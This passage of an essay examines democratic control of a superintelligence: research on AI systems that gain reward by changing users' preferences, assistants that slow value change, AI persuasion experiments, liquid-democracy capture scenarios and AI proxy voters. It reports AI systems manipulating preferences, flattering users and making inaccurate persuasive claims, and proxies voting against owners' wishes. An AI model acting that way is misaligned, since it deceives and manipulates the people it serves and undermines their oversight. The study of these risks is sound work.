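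Bob does not believe conspiracy theories, and he wants the system never to show him any, even if he later comes to believe them. If he does become a conspiracy theorist, he will want the system always to show them. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

Now suppose the system maximises Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. It loses 100 points the first time it shows him conspiracy theories, while he still hates them, and gains 100 points every time after that.

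| Steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

From the third step onwards, the system scores higher by changing Bob than by leaving him alone. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a person with two cognitive states, where the system can cause a change from one to the other that nobody can reverse. If the person can be more satisfied on average after the change than under any policy that avoids it, changing the person is optimal for a system that plans far enough ahead. A standing order with no end date encourages such long-term planning.

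Planning only one step ahead wouldn't solve the problem. It would lead a system to choose clickbait that it would reject if it looked further ahead, because clickbait pleases readers immediately but disappoints them later.

One objection is that if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have scored it at −1,000, or low enough to outweigh the later rewards. Carroll and colleagues answer that the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop.

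The system could instead judge every step by Bob's initial preferences, and it would then leave natural Bob alone. But if Bob were a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system would keep him one, and if he recovered, it would influence him to become one again, against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A superintelligence that permanently served the preferences of Swiss voters in 1959 would have had a reason to prevent the change of mind that gave women the vote in 1971. Asking people again every few years might not help, because those whose preferences the system had held in place would ask it to continue.

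Serving people's initial preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An AI system that serves this ambition motivates him to become one. He then hates the life and scores every step at −10, but the system keeps encouraging him.

We can't tell from the numbers alone which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman, Diana, whose AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudges while she is tired and wants them once she has energy. Her scores are identical to Bob's, so people who want the trainer to nudge Diana but want Bob's system to leave him alone, as many would, are relying on something outside the mathematics.

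### Eight ways to choose the judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of what an aligned system should maximise. The definitions differ mainly in which version of the person judges the system's actions.

| Definition | Who judges | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Does the same to Bob, even if there is only one step |
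| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks preferences in, and makes Derek a miserable poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he or she would have become without the system | Can't help people improve on that, and still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how preferences develop | Often leaves the system nothing to do |
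| Myopic reward | The person now, with no thought for later steps | Serves clickbait and can't plan |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state chosen as the right one | Somebody has to choose it, and serving it can still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Often leaves the system nothing to do |

Several of these resemble ways of voting. A yearly vote on whether citizens are satisfied works like real-time reward, a single verdict at the end of a ten-year programme like final reward, and a standing order that nobody can amend like initial reward. A constitution, or an estimate of what people would want if they knew more, privileges one set of preferences over the rest.

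ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues devised, is the most cautious. Its letters stand for "unambiguous desirability", which means that every version of the person expects the system's policy to be at least as good as inaction:

expected total under R_θ with the policy ≥ expected total under R_θ with inaction, for every θ

The system must choose a passing policy such that no other passing policy would be better for one version of the person without being worse for another. Bob's system would have to do nothing, because natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories.

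This definition would become more restrictive as the system became more capable. It rules out anything the system could lead any citizen to oppose, and a superintelligence could presumably lead people to hold some very strange opinions. Even a vaccine might be ruled out if the system could persuade someone to object to vaccines.

Carroll and colleagues use tiny examples and assume that somebody already knows what each version of the person would want. They point out that real systems would have to learn this, which makes the problem harder. They also think the same mathematics could describe a society's changing preferences, but they analyse only individuals.

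### When a whole population changes

Later work has extended the question to populations. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model a society in which everyone has a personal AI assistant. A person's values, V, move towards those of friends and towards E, the values that suit current conditions. They also move towards M, the assistant's picture of the person, which it builds from the past. Without the friends and some random variation, the rules are:

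next V = V + α(M − V) + w(E − V)

next M = M + λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant pulls the person towards its picture, w is how quickly people learn from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates the picture. If conditions change at a steady speed v, these rules imply that people's values eventually trail behind by

(v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

An assistant can hold people back just by being faithful to what they used to want. In an invented example with v = 1 and w = 0.5, people's values trail by 2 units when no assistant pulls on them. An assistant with a strong pull and an outdated picture of those values (α = 0.8, λ = 0.1) increases the gap to 18. If the same assistant updates its picture quickly (λ = 0.8), the gap is only 4.

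People may not notice, because in the model they trust an assistant that agrees with them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". If institutions also depend on people's values, the assistants slow down both the values and the institutions.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence whenever people's values stop suiting their conditions. In a simulation, this lets people adapt after a sudden change, especially if the assistant also updates faster. But someone has to know which values suit the conditions, and that is much of what citizens argue about in politics. A superintelligence that made this judgment for them would be deciding which of their opinions were out of date. Tomašev and colleagues admit that their model treats every change in conditions as one people should adapt to. If human rights were eroding, they write, an attachment to old preferences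 might protect people.

### How persuasive current AI is

These models show when influence would pay, but not whether an AI system could exert it. Experiments with current models give some idea.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved opinion compared with the control group, and how many more points AI moved it.

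| Human persuaders | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

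Forty-three of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They then moved opinion by 9.7 points, but the AI still beat them by 4.1 points. The researchers also tested a version of the AI limited to the debaters' speed and length. It averaged 55 words after a 92-second wait, while the unrestricted version wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted version did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, 95 percent confidence interval −1.7 to +1.6).

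The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all groups, the number of claims closely tracked how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted this less well. People were also bad at noticing errors. The share of claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the other side had lied.

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to groups of humans. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

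Two studies from December 2025 found similar effects. In one, *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had people talk to a model that supported one of the two leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish national election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do. In all three countries, according to Nature Asia (2025), models made more inaccurate claims when they supported the right-wing candidate. A commentary quoted there suggests this may be due to an imbalance in the models' knowledge, which can spread errors unevenly even when they are told to be truthful.

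The other study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested what makes AI persuasive, using 19 models, 76,977 people and 707 political issues. A model told to fill the conversation with facts and evidence was 27 percent more persuasive than one simply told to persuade. Tailoring messages to the individual added less than one point. Techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing claims runs short of good ones. David Rand, who worked on both studies, told Science News that the loss of accuracy does not happen because lies are more convincing than the truth.

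Model size mattered less than training. Using ten times as much computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points in persuasiveness, but two versions of the same model, GPT-4o, differed by 3.5 points because their developer had trained them differently. A superintelligence's makers could therefore have some choice over how persuasive it is. They would have less control over how persuasive other people's models are, since a small open model with extra training for persuasion matched or beat one version of GPT-4o.

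Researchers disagree about whether conversation makes a model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that talking with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* measured shifts of 2.5 to 4 points and found no evidence that conversation or tailored messages worked better than one generic message.

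### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study of 19 models, 36 to 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, about a third of the effect on voters lasted more than a month.

The longest follow-up found much weaker lasting effects. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the people from their experiments with debaters and canvassers, five to ten months after the conversations. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When people in the donation experiment received another £1, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to how much they donated.

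So a single conversation would have the most influence on a vote held the next morning. But a superintelligence could talk to the same person every day for years. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations with AI add up, whether repetition keeps a temporary effect going, or whether people tire of listening.

### What the experiments cannot show

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately tested persuasion by telling a model which side to take. A superintelligence might never receive such an instruction, so the results are weak evidence of how much it would influence people by seeking approval or giving ordinary advice. There is some separate evidence for both. Flattery by chatbots, which researchers call sycophancy, fits what Carroll and colleagues would expect from training on approval. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's policy views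 shifted after they wrote with help from an opinionated model.

The experiments also measured opinions about particular proposals and candidates, which may depend on beliefs about facts. Changing someone's mind about whether a rent cap would work is different from changing whether they care about tenants. A superintelligence could also influence people without saying anything, by changing their jobs, towns and schools, because people get used to what surrounds them.

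The people in these studies had volunteered for paid surveys and were talking to strangers. In the experiments with debaters, AI got its best results in typed exchanges of about 15 minutes, which most voters might refuse to have. Friends and doctors whom people already trust may be harder for AI to out-persuade, and participants in the donation test had only £1 at stake. These limitations suggest that the figures overstate what current models could do in a real campaign. But a superintelligence might exceed the figures by finding arguments that neither current models nor champion debaters can.

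### Safeguards

The best-supported safeguard is to limit how much the system can write and how fast. That removed AI's advantage over the coached debaters. But every citizen would still be talking to a system as persuasive as a champion debater, and in a country of 40 million adults it might argue the same side to all of them. Voters would therefore also need to limit how often the system could raise a subject. One drawback is that people who talked to the slower AI felt they had learned less, by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. The limit might also work less well on a superintelligence, which might need fewer words to persuade.

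Voters could also require the system to stop discussing a subject several months before a vote on it. If the effects fade as they did in the follow-up, most of the influence of a short campaign would be gone by the vote. The rule would have to cover human campaigners who use AI, or they would continue to influence voters during those months. It would also delay urgent orders.

**Rival advisers** would give voters the other side of the argument. In the election experiments, models moved people towards either candidate, so it seems plausible that two equally able advisers would partly offset each other's influence, although none of these studies had two opposing models argue with the same voter. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if both sides can use the best AI, its developers could favour one side by deciding which positions it will argue for. The uneven errors in the election experiments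 show that giving both sides the same model may not make the contest equal. Rival advisers, like rival drafters of ballot questions, could also share a mistake, such as assuming that people should live in cities.

Warnings about an adviser's bias have some effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people who thought a model was politically biased rated it as less persuasive. But the stronger version of the warning also reduced their trust in AI chatbots generally and their support for politicians who use AI to gather information on policy. People who distrust all advice equally would be harder to manipulate, but they would also be less likely to accept good advice.

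**Preferences recorded beforehand** would let voters compare their later opinions with their earlier ones. Each citizen could record what they want from housing before the system says anything about it. Giving these records authority over later votes would lock in old preferences, so it would be better to use them to detect large shifts, which could trigger an inquiry or a second vote. The records would have to come from an interview that did not steer the answers. They would show that people's preferences had changed, but not whether the system was the cause.

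**Untouched comparison groups** could help to answer that. The country could choose people at random, keep them away from the system's advice on a subject, and compare their votes with everyone else's. The persuasion experiments used the same method. The groups would be a manageable size. If opinion were divided about equally, 10,000 people in each group would give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting a two-percentage-point difference.

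Keeping the group free of the system's influence would be much harder. Its members would talk to neighbours who had taken the advice, read news written with the system's help and live in towns it had planned. If the system influenced them indirectly, the two groups would look alike and the test would miss most of that influence. A group could probably avoid advice on one referendum for a few months, but not the effects of a superintelligence on a whole society for twenty years. A difference between the groups could also have an innocent explanation, such as the advised group knowing more about gene drives.

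**Asking people beforehand** whether they would endorse a change comes closest to addressing the real objection to what happened to Bob, which is that he would have refused. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score changes in their own preferences, though their model doesn't do this directly. But tired Diana would also refuse her trainer's nudges, and many Swiss men in 1959 would presumably have refused to let anyone change their minds about women's suffrage. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whom Tomašev and colleagues discuss, argues that some experiences change people in ways they can't understand in advance. For example, someone who has never lived in a city may not know what they are refusing.

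Voters could avoid some of these problems by approving methods of persuasion instead of conclusions. Bob could agree to hear accurate evidence from both sides and accept whatever he then came to believe, but rule out flattery, concealment and daily repetition. The same rule would let the Swiss men's opinions change without anyone deciding the result in advance. An obedient system would follow the rule and report its methods if voters asked. It could still influence them by accident, through the order of the evidence or the kind of town it builds, and voters would have to think of those effects before they could ask about them.

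## Liquid democracy and the concentration of delegated votes

Liquid democracy lets voters who have no time to study a question delegate their votes to someone who does, and take them back at any time by voting directly. This is meant to let people who understand each question decide it, but the same few people could end up deciding most questions.

### Counting delegated votes

The count works like this:

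1. Each voter votes, abstains or names a delegate.
2. A program follows each delegated vote from person to person until it reaches someone who voted.
3. If the chain loops back on itself, or ends at someone who didn't vote, a fallback rule decides what happens to the votes in it.
4. Each person who voted gets a weight, which is the number of votes that reached them, including their own. The side with more weight wins.

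Suppose eleven people are deciding whether the superintelligence should build a reservoir, and the fallback rule is to ignore votes that reach nobody.

| Voter | Choice | Where the vote ends |
|---|---|---|
| Amir | Votes yes | Yes |
| Bea | Delegates to Amir | Yes, through Amir |
| Carl | Delegates to Bea | Yes, through Amir |
| Dina | Delegates to Carl | Yes, through Amir |
| Eli | Votes no | No |
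| Fay | Delegates to Eli | No, through Eli |
| Gus | Votes no | No |
| Hana | Delegates to Ivo | Lost in a cycle |
| Ivo | Delegates to Hana | Lost in a cycle |
| Jun | Abstains | Not cast |
| Kim | Delegates to Jun | Lost |

Amir has a weight of 4, Eli 2 and Gus 1. The reservoir wins 4 to 3, although only one person voted for it directly and two voted against. If Carl voted no instead, he would take Dina's vote with him, and the reservoir would lose 5 to 2.

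A different fallback rule could also change the result. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (Li and Pournaras, 2026) lets voters rank several delegates. If Hana had named Gus as her second choice, the program could break the cycle by sending her vote to him. Ivo's vote would follow hers, and the reservoir would lose 5 to 4.

### Why votes collect in a few hands

People can only delegate their votes to someone they have heard of, which favors people who are already prominent. If voters can also see how many votes each delegate holds, they may take a large number as a sign of quality, and each delegation would then make that delegate more likely to receive another.

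Li and Pournaras simulate this with a number, h, that sets how strongly voters follow the crowd. In models of this kind, a delegate's chance of being chosen is proportional to the number of votes they already have, raised to the power h. If one delegate has 20 votes and an otherwise identical rival has 10, the first is twice as likely to get the next vote when h is 1, and four times as likely when h is 2. When h is 0, popularity makes no difference.

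In simulations based on a budget vote in the Swiss town of Aarau, the largest delegate received 14 percent of delegations when voters couldn't see one another's choices, and 64 percent when h was 1.5. Nobody has measured h for delegated votes, but studies of comparable online networks put it between 0 and 1.5, so 64 percent is at the upper end of what seems plausible.

Chains of delegation concentrate votes further, because popular delegates can pass everything they hold to someone even more popular. In a separate simulation of 150 voters who could see delegations and pass them on, nearly all the votes reached one person. When delegations were hidden, the largest share was about 24 percent. The winner depended partly on who got an early lead, and so was not necessarily the wisest delegate.

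### How few votes it takes to rule

A delegate can control a vote without holding anywhere near half of the electorate's votes. Suppose a delegate holds 15 percent of all votes and only 40 percent of all votes are cast. A majority is anything over 20 percent, so the delegate needs just over 5 more percentage points from the other 25, or just over one fifth of the other votes cast. In general, if a delegate holds a share d of all votes and turnout is t, the fraction of the other votes needed is just over

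(t/2 − d) / (t − d)

| Turnout, including delegated votes | What a delegate with 15% of all votes needs from the other votes cast |
|---|---|
| 80% | Just over 38% |
| 60% | Just over 33% |
| 40% | Just over 20% |
| 30% | One vote |
| Below 30% | Nothing |

A delegate's power therefore depends on everyone else's votes as well as the delegate's own. The Banzhaf index measures this power by listing every group of voters that could vote yes together. A voter is a "swing" voter in a group if the group wins with that voter and loses without them. The index is the fraction of a voter's groups in which that voter is a swing voter.

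*Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (Kling, Kunegis and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of three people with voting weights of 5, 4 and 1. Each belongs to four possible groups. The person with 5 votes is a swing voter in three of them, and the other two are swing voters in one each, so the indices are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. The person with 4 votes has no more power than the person with 1. In the reservoir vote, Amir's index is 1 and everyone else's is 0, because he holds four of the seven votes cast.

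The index can underestimate a person's power. It gives Carl none because he cast no ballot, although he could have reversed the result. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2026) instead measures power by a person's position in the network of delegations. The index also treats yes and no as equally likely. Kling and colleagues found that it underestimated how often powerful delegates could decide real votes, in which people usually said yes.

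### Whether delegation improves decisions

Concentration might be acceptable if the votes went to people who make better decisions. Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia tested this idea in *Liquid Democracy*, using questions with a right answer. They generously assumed that people delegate only to someone more likely to be right than they are.

In the simplest example, one well-known voter is right 80 percent of the time and everyone else is right two thirds of the time. By the Condorcet jury theorem, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right if everyone votes independently. If they all delegate to the well-known voter instead, the group is right only 80 percent of the time, however large it is, even though each person delegated to someone more accurate than themselves.

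Kahng and colleagues then asked whether a cleverer way of delegating could avoid this. They set two modest requirements:

- **Positive gain:** in some electorates, however large, delegation makes the right decision more likely by at least some fixed amount.
- **Do no harm:** as electorates grow, any loss from delegation shrinks towards zero.

Kahng and colleagues proved that no "local" rule can meet both conditions. A rule is local if voters decide whether to delegate by looking only at the people they know. Any local rule with positive gain must lead voters to delegate in some situation. Kahng and colleagues constructed a large electorate in which many voters are in that situation and all know the same few experts. If each of k experts is right with probability p, all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. When that happens, they outvote everyone else, even though the electorate would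 almost certainly have been right without delegation.

The theorem shows that such electorates can exist, not that they are common. Kahng and colleagues also found that both requirements can be met if a central program assigns the delegations and caps each delegate's weight. This works if no voter is almost always right or almost always wrong, and if the cap grows more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the number of voters. For 40 million voters, that square root is about 4. This result concerns growth rates and doesn't set a cap for any particular country, but it doesn't justify letting delegates hold millions of votes.

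Halpern, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *In Defense of Fluid Democracy*, defend the system without a central program. In their model, voters can delegate to anyone in the electorate, not just to people they know. They prove that delegation does no harm, with high probability, if two conditions hold:

- The largest delegate's share of the electorate shrinks towards zero as the electorate grows.
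- Delegation raises the average competence behind each vote by at least a fixed amount.

Both conditions hold, for example, if everyone has the same chance of delegating and chooses a delegate independently, with a mild preference for competent people. So the disagreement is largely about how people choose delegates. If they copy one another, as in the simulations by Li and Pournaras, the first condition can fail.

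The defence also assumes that delegates make independent mistakes, but they might not if they all took advice from the same superintelligence. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (2026) restates both requirements for votes that are not independent.

### Too much delegation in the laboratory

In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested how people delegate when they know who the experts are. In one version, groups of five guessed which of two boxes held a prize. The expert's hint was right 70 percent of the time, and the other four members' hints were each right between 50 and 70 percent of the time.

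The theory predicts that a little delegation helps. People should delegate only if their own hint is right less than about 54 percent of the time, which is true of about one non-expert in five. The group would then be right 73.1 percent of the time, compared with 71.7 percent if everyone votes and 70 percent if everyone delegates. Someone whose hint is right 60 percent of the time should vote, even though the expert knows more, because an additional independent opinion helps the group decide correctly.

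People delegated two to three and a half times as often as the theory recommends. The differences in accuracy between liquid democracy and ordinary majority voting were too small to be statistically significant, so the researchers used the data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times. On decisions where the two methods disagreed, majority voting was right more often in about 70 percent of the simulations for groups of five, and in 67 percent for groups of 15.

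A second experiment, in which people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, gave a similar result. In both experiments, letting people abstain worked better than letting them delegate, because it removed weak guesses without giving any particular voter more weight.

These experts were only slightly better than everyone else. Mooers and colleagues calculate that delegation could raise accuracy by 14 percent in a group of five if the expert were right 90 percent of the time, but that abstention would help almost exactly as much.

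### Powerful delegates in the German Pirate Party

The largest political test took place in the German Pirate Party, which used the LiquidFeedback platform to find out what its members thought. Kling and colleagues analysed the platform's records from August 2010 to November 2013, covering 13,836 users, 499,009 votes and 6,517 proposals. Members could delegate their votes on all issues, in one policy area, or on a single issue.

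Most people received no delegations, and only 38 ever held more than 100. One of the most powerful delegates was a linguistics professor whose "vote was like a decree", according to a *Der Spiegel* report that Kahng and colleagues quote. Inequality among delegates grew over time.

However, the powerful delegates seldom imposed their will. Removing every delegated vote would have left 84.9 percent of the results unchanged. When powerful delegates could have reversed a result, they did so only about a third of the time, and they tended to agree with the majority more than ordinary users did. Kling and colleagues suggest that they behaved well because their votes were public and their supporters could withdraw delegations immediately.

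That restraint is encouraging, but delegates may not show it when the stakes are higher. A Pirate Party delegate who defied the majority could change a statement of the members' opinion. Controlling a superintelligence for one vote could gain a delegate far more, and they might never need supporters again. Kling and colleagues themselves warn against assuming that the restraint will last.

Delegates also had plenty of freedom to ignore their supporters. Before delegating, people had voted the same way as their future delegate 61 percent of the time, while two users picked at random agreed 51 percent of the time.

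### Blockchain organisations

More money is at stake in decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, which let people govern blockchain projects by voting with digital tokens. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) puts the treasuries of major DAOs at over $8 billion. Each token usually carries one vote, and holders can delegate their votes while keeping the tokens.

Andrew Hall and Sho Miyazaki studied 18 of these projects, with over 250,000 voters and 1,700 proposals. On average, holders had delegated 17 percent of voting tokens, and the most popular delegates held a large share of those tokens. In *Liquid democracy in the wild*, Hall concludes that the basic obstacle is low participation, not excessive delegation. This is consistent with the laboratory results, because Mooers and colleagues paid people to take part and asked them to choose, while most token holders never make a choice.

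Low participation leaves a small group in charge. *Concave is the New Linear* reports that only about 5 percent of tokens typically vote. According to *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026), the ten largest holders had more than half the voting power in 39 (81.3 percent) of the DAOs it examined. Delegation concentrated power further. Li and Pournaras cite a study of eighteen DAOs in which delegates voted on only about a third of proposals.

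Because people can buy tokens, DAOs would be unequal even without delegation, so these figures overstate how concentrated votes would become in a country where everyone has one vote. The way people choose delegates is more relevant. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) describes research on Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, where delegations went disproportionately to people with few tokens of their own and to those linked to major venture capital firms. Delegates whose earlier proposals had succeeded also tended to attract more delegations.

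As in the Pirate Party, people who could swing a vote in a DAO rarely did, according to *Slaying the Dragon* (2025). But the paper also reports that in 7.54 percent of 872 DAOs, insiders had enough votes on average to govern alone.

### How a delegate could take control

Suppose a country of 40 million adults commands a superintelligence through liquid democracy, and a popular doctor wants to take over.

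1. **She wins trust.** For several years she explains health policy clearly and votes as her followers would wish.
2. **She gathers idle votes.** Six million people, or 15 percent of the electorate, delegate their votes to her on every subject. Most then stop checking what she does with them.
3. **She waits for a quiet vote.** An ally proposes a dull-sounding "update to the delegation timetable", which would make people wait a year before they could take back a vote. Only 11.2 million votes are cast, a turnout of 28 percent, and 6 million of them are hers.
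4. **She strikes.** She votes yes in the last minute. She has 53.6 percent of the votes cast, so the order passes even if everyone else opposes it.
5. **She locks it in.** The superintelligence carries out the order at once. By the time her followers hear about it, they can't take back their votes, and she can use them on something bigger.

Nobody has forged a vote, and the superintelligence has obeyed the public's rules. The doctor might not want power herself, since somebody else could bribe or threaten her. Li and Pournaras report that on Arbitrum, a blockchain network, people can openly buy delegated votes on individual proposals. They also note that members of the US Electoral College received death threats in 2016, and that two resigned instead of voting.

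### Safeguards against capture

The most obvious defence is to cap the votes a delegate can hold. With a cap of 1 percent of all votes, the doctor could hold only 400,000. But she could ask her other followers to delegate to fourteen colleagues who had promised to vote with her. DAOs have a similar problem, because rules that give large holders fewer votes per token fail when a holder divides the tokens among many accounts. A country that checked everyone's identity could prevent fake delegates, but it couldn't stop real delegates from agreeing to vote together. It could apply a single cap to delegates who always vote the same way, but that would also punish those who agree without coordinating.

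A cap would still make the plan harder, since any of the colleagues could expose it or refuse at the last moment. With a cap of 4,000 votes, the doctor would need about 1,500 delegates in total. But the cap would also prevent many voters from delegating to the person they trust most.

Delegations could also expire unless voters renewed them, which would remove many idle votes, but the effect depends on who renews. Suppose turnout is 40 percent of the electorate, of which 15 points come through the doctor, 15 through other delegates and 10 from people who vote directly. For a majority, the doctor needs just over 20 percent of the other votes. If half of all delegators renew, she needs about 29 percent. But if she campaigns and 80 percent of her followers renew, while only half of the others do, she needs about 16 percent, so expiry would have made her stronger.

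Letting voters name several delegates can help in two ways. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) explores having a program choose among each voter's delegates to spread the votes out. Alternatively, voters can rank their delegates as backups and add a ballot of their own in case they all fail. In simulations by Li and Pournaras based on 20 real budget votes, removing the most popular 30 percent of delegates lost 26.4 percent of votes when each voter had one delegate, but only 3 percent when voters had backups and a personal ballot.

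Backups protect against delegates who disappear, but they would not have stopped the doctor, who turned up and voted. They can also produce strange results. *Preferential Delegation and the Problem of Negative Voting Weight* proves that no system of ranked delegates can satisfy seven reasonable requirements at once. One of the seven is that a winning proposal must not lose because someone who would have abstained delegates to one of its supporters.

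Delays would counter the doctor's plan more directly. If delegates had to vote publicly a week before the polls closed, their followers would have time to overrule them. The doctor would lose if just over 400,000 of her 6 million followers, less than 7 percent, took back their votes and voted no, and everyone who wasn't her follower also opposed her. A waiting period before the superintelligence acts would give slower voters another chance, if they could reopen the vote during it.

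But people who have stopped paying attention won't notice a delay unless somebody warns them. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* describes a case in which a warning worked. A prominent member of a DAO alerted others to a proposal, and many voted against it at the last minute. A superintelligence could tell all of the doctor's followers how she had voted and that she could decide the result alone. It would have to save these warnings for important cases, or people would learn to ignore them.

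Li and Pournaras propose encrypting delegations until the count, so that voters can't follow the crowd and bribers can't check whether people delegated as promised. But encryption would also prevent anyone from warning the public about how many votes a delegate holds. A country could compromise by hiding the totals while people choose their delegates and revealing them a week before the polls close, although bribers would then know which delegates to approach that week.

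The doctor's plan also relied on delegated votes to change the rules of delegation. A country could count only direct votes on those rules, so that her 6 million followers would have to vote for the change themselves. Turnout would probably be low, so the country would also need to require a minimum number of direct votes. Otherwise, a small organised group could pass the change.

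## AI proxies that vote on citizens' behalf

Giving each citizen an AI proxy that votes only for them would avoid the concentration of votes that liquid democracy allows. But if millions of proxies run on the same model, they may all make the same errors in predicting what citizens want.

### From personal bots to a chamber of proxies

In 2018, the physicist César Hidalgo proposed that every citizen should train a personal bot, an idea he called augmented democracy. *The Perfect Politician* (Lechterman) describes how these bots would negotiate with one another to write and approve laws, reducing or ending the role of politicians. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) explains part of the idea's appeal. Parties offer policies in bundles, so a voter who likes a party's health policy has to accept its tax policy too. A proxy could vote on each policy separately.

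Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, would let owners decide how much freedom to give their proxies and when to step in. Lavi compares the proxy to a hired lawyer, who uses skills the client lacks to serve the client, rather than to a digital copy of its owner. Lavi admits that the plan is almost paradoxical, because powerful people would have to set it up and then give up their power.

In October 2026, Scott Alexander described a more ambitious version, the "Parliament of Angels", on Astral Codex Ten. People might train their proxies by writing essays, answering a questionnaire, or naming a favourite pundit and saying where they disagree. The proxies would vote as those people would if they were smarter, better informed and willing to negotiate for thousands of hours. People could still override their proxies and cast their own votes.

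### How a proxy works

Most designs have the same five steps:

1. **The proxy asks its owner for views.** The questions can influence the answers. Low and Duys, in *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, give the example of a ban on social media for children under 15. A parent who has just talked about children's mental health will lean towards the ban, and the same parent will lean against it after a question about whether the state should control what teenagers do online.
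2. **It builds a model of the owner.** It can keep notes and reread them before each vote, or its developer can fine-tune it, which means training it further on people's past choices. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, note that fine-tuning can improve accuracy but may work badly on subjects missing from the training data.
3. **It votes or bargains.** It estimates how likely the owner is to support a proposal, and then casts a vote or trades it for something the owner wants more.
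4. **It reports back.**
5. **The owner corrects it.** A correction can change one vote or the proxy's whole picture of its owner.

### How well proxies predict their owners

Free Systems' *Training AI to Govern for Us* describes a 2026 test in a Stanford class of 30. Students voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that their votes would later serve as a test. They then talked to an AI system about their views, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read a record of their answers and voted on their behalf. The proxies matched the students' own votes 62 percent of the time on average, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

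A coin toss is a weak baseline. If students had split 65 to 35 on a typical proposal, a program that ignored individual differences and always voted with the class majority would have matched their votes 65 percent of the time.

Two proxies got all ten votes right, which would happen by luck in fewer than one class in 2,000. One owner had asked the AI for questions it predicted she would find hard, and the other had told it to argue with him. These methods seem worth testing again, but there were too few students to show that the methods caused the perfect scores.

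The class then put the proxies into a mock legislature. Each had 100 tokens to spend on other proxies' votes, software enforced the deals, and students could only watch. One proxy sold its vote on the proposal its owner cared about least and spent the tokens on votes on the other two, and the owner thought he would have wanted that. Another voted against all its owner's preferences and gave no clear reason. A third changed sides on the proposal its owner cared about most, and she couldn't tell why. Many proxies spent tokens on votes they already had. Most had learned what their owners thought but not how much they cared or what they would refuse to trade, which a proxy also needs to know to negotiate for them.

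Gudiño-Rosero tested older models on a larger set of choices. In 2022, 267 Brazilians made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies taken from the programmes of the two main presidential candidates. He fine-tuned each model on half of the participants and had it predict the other half's choices from details such as age, education and political leaning. The best model, LLaMA-2, was right 76.7 percent of the time, and three others were right about 70 percent of the time. The models usually did better than a rule that assumed people always chose their own side's policies. But they predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives', and graduates' more accurately than non-graduates'. Some also changed their answers when the two options swapped places.

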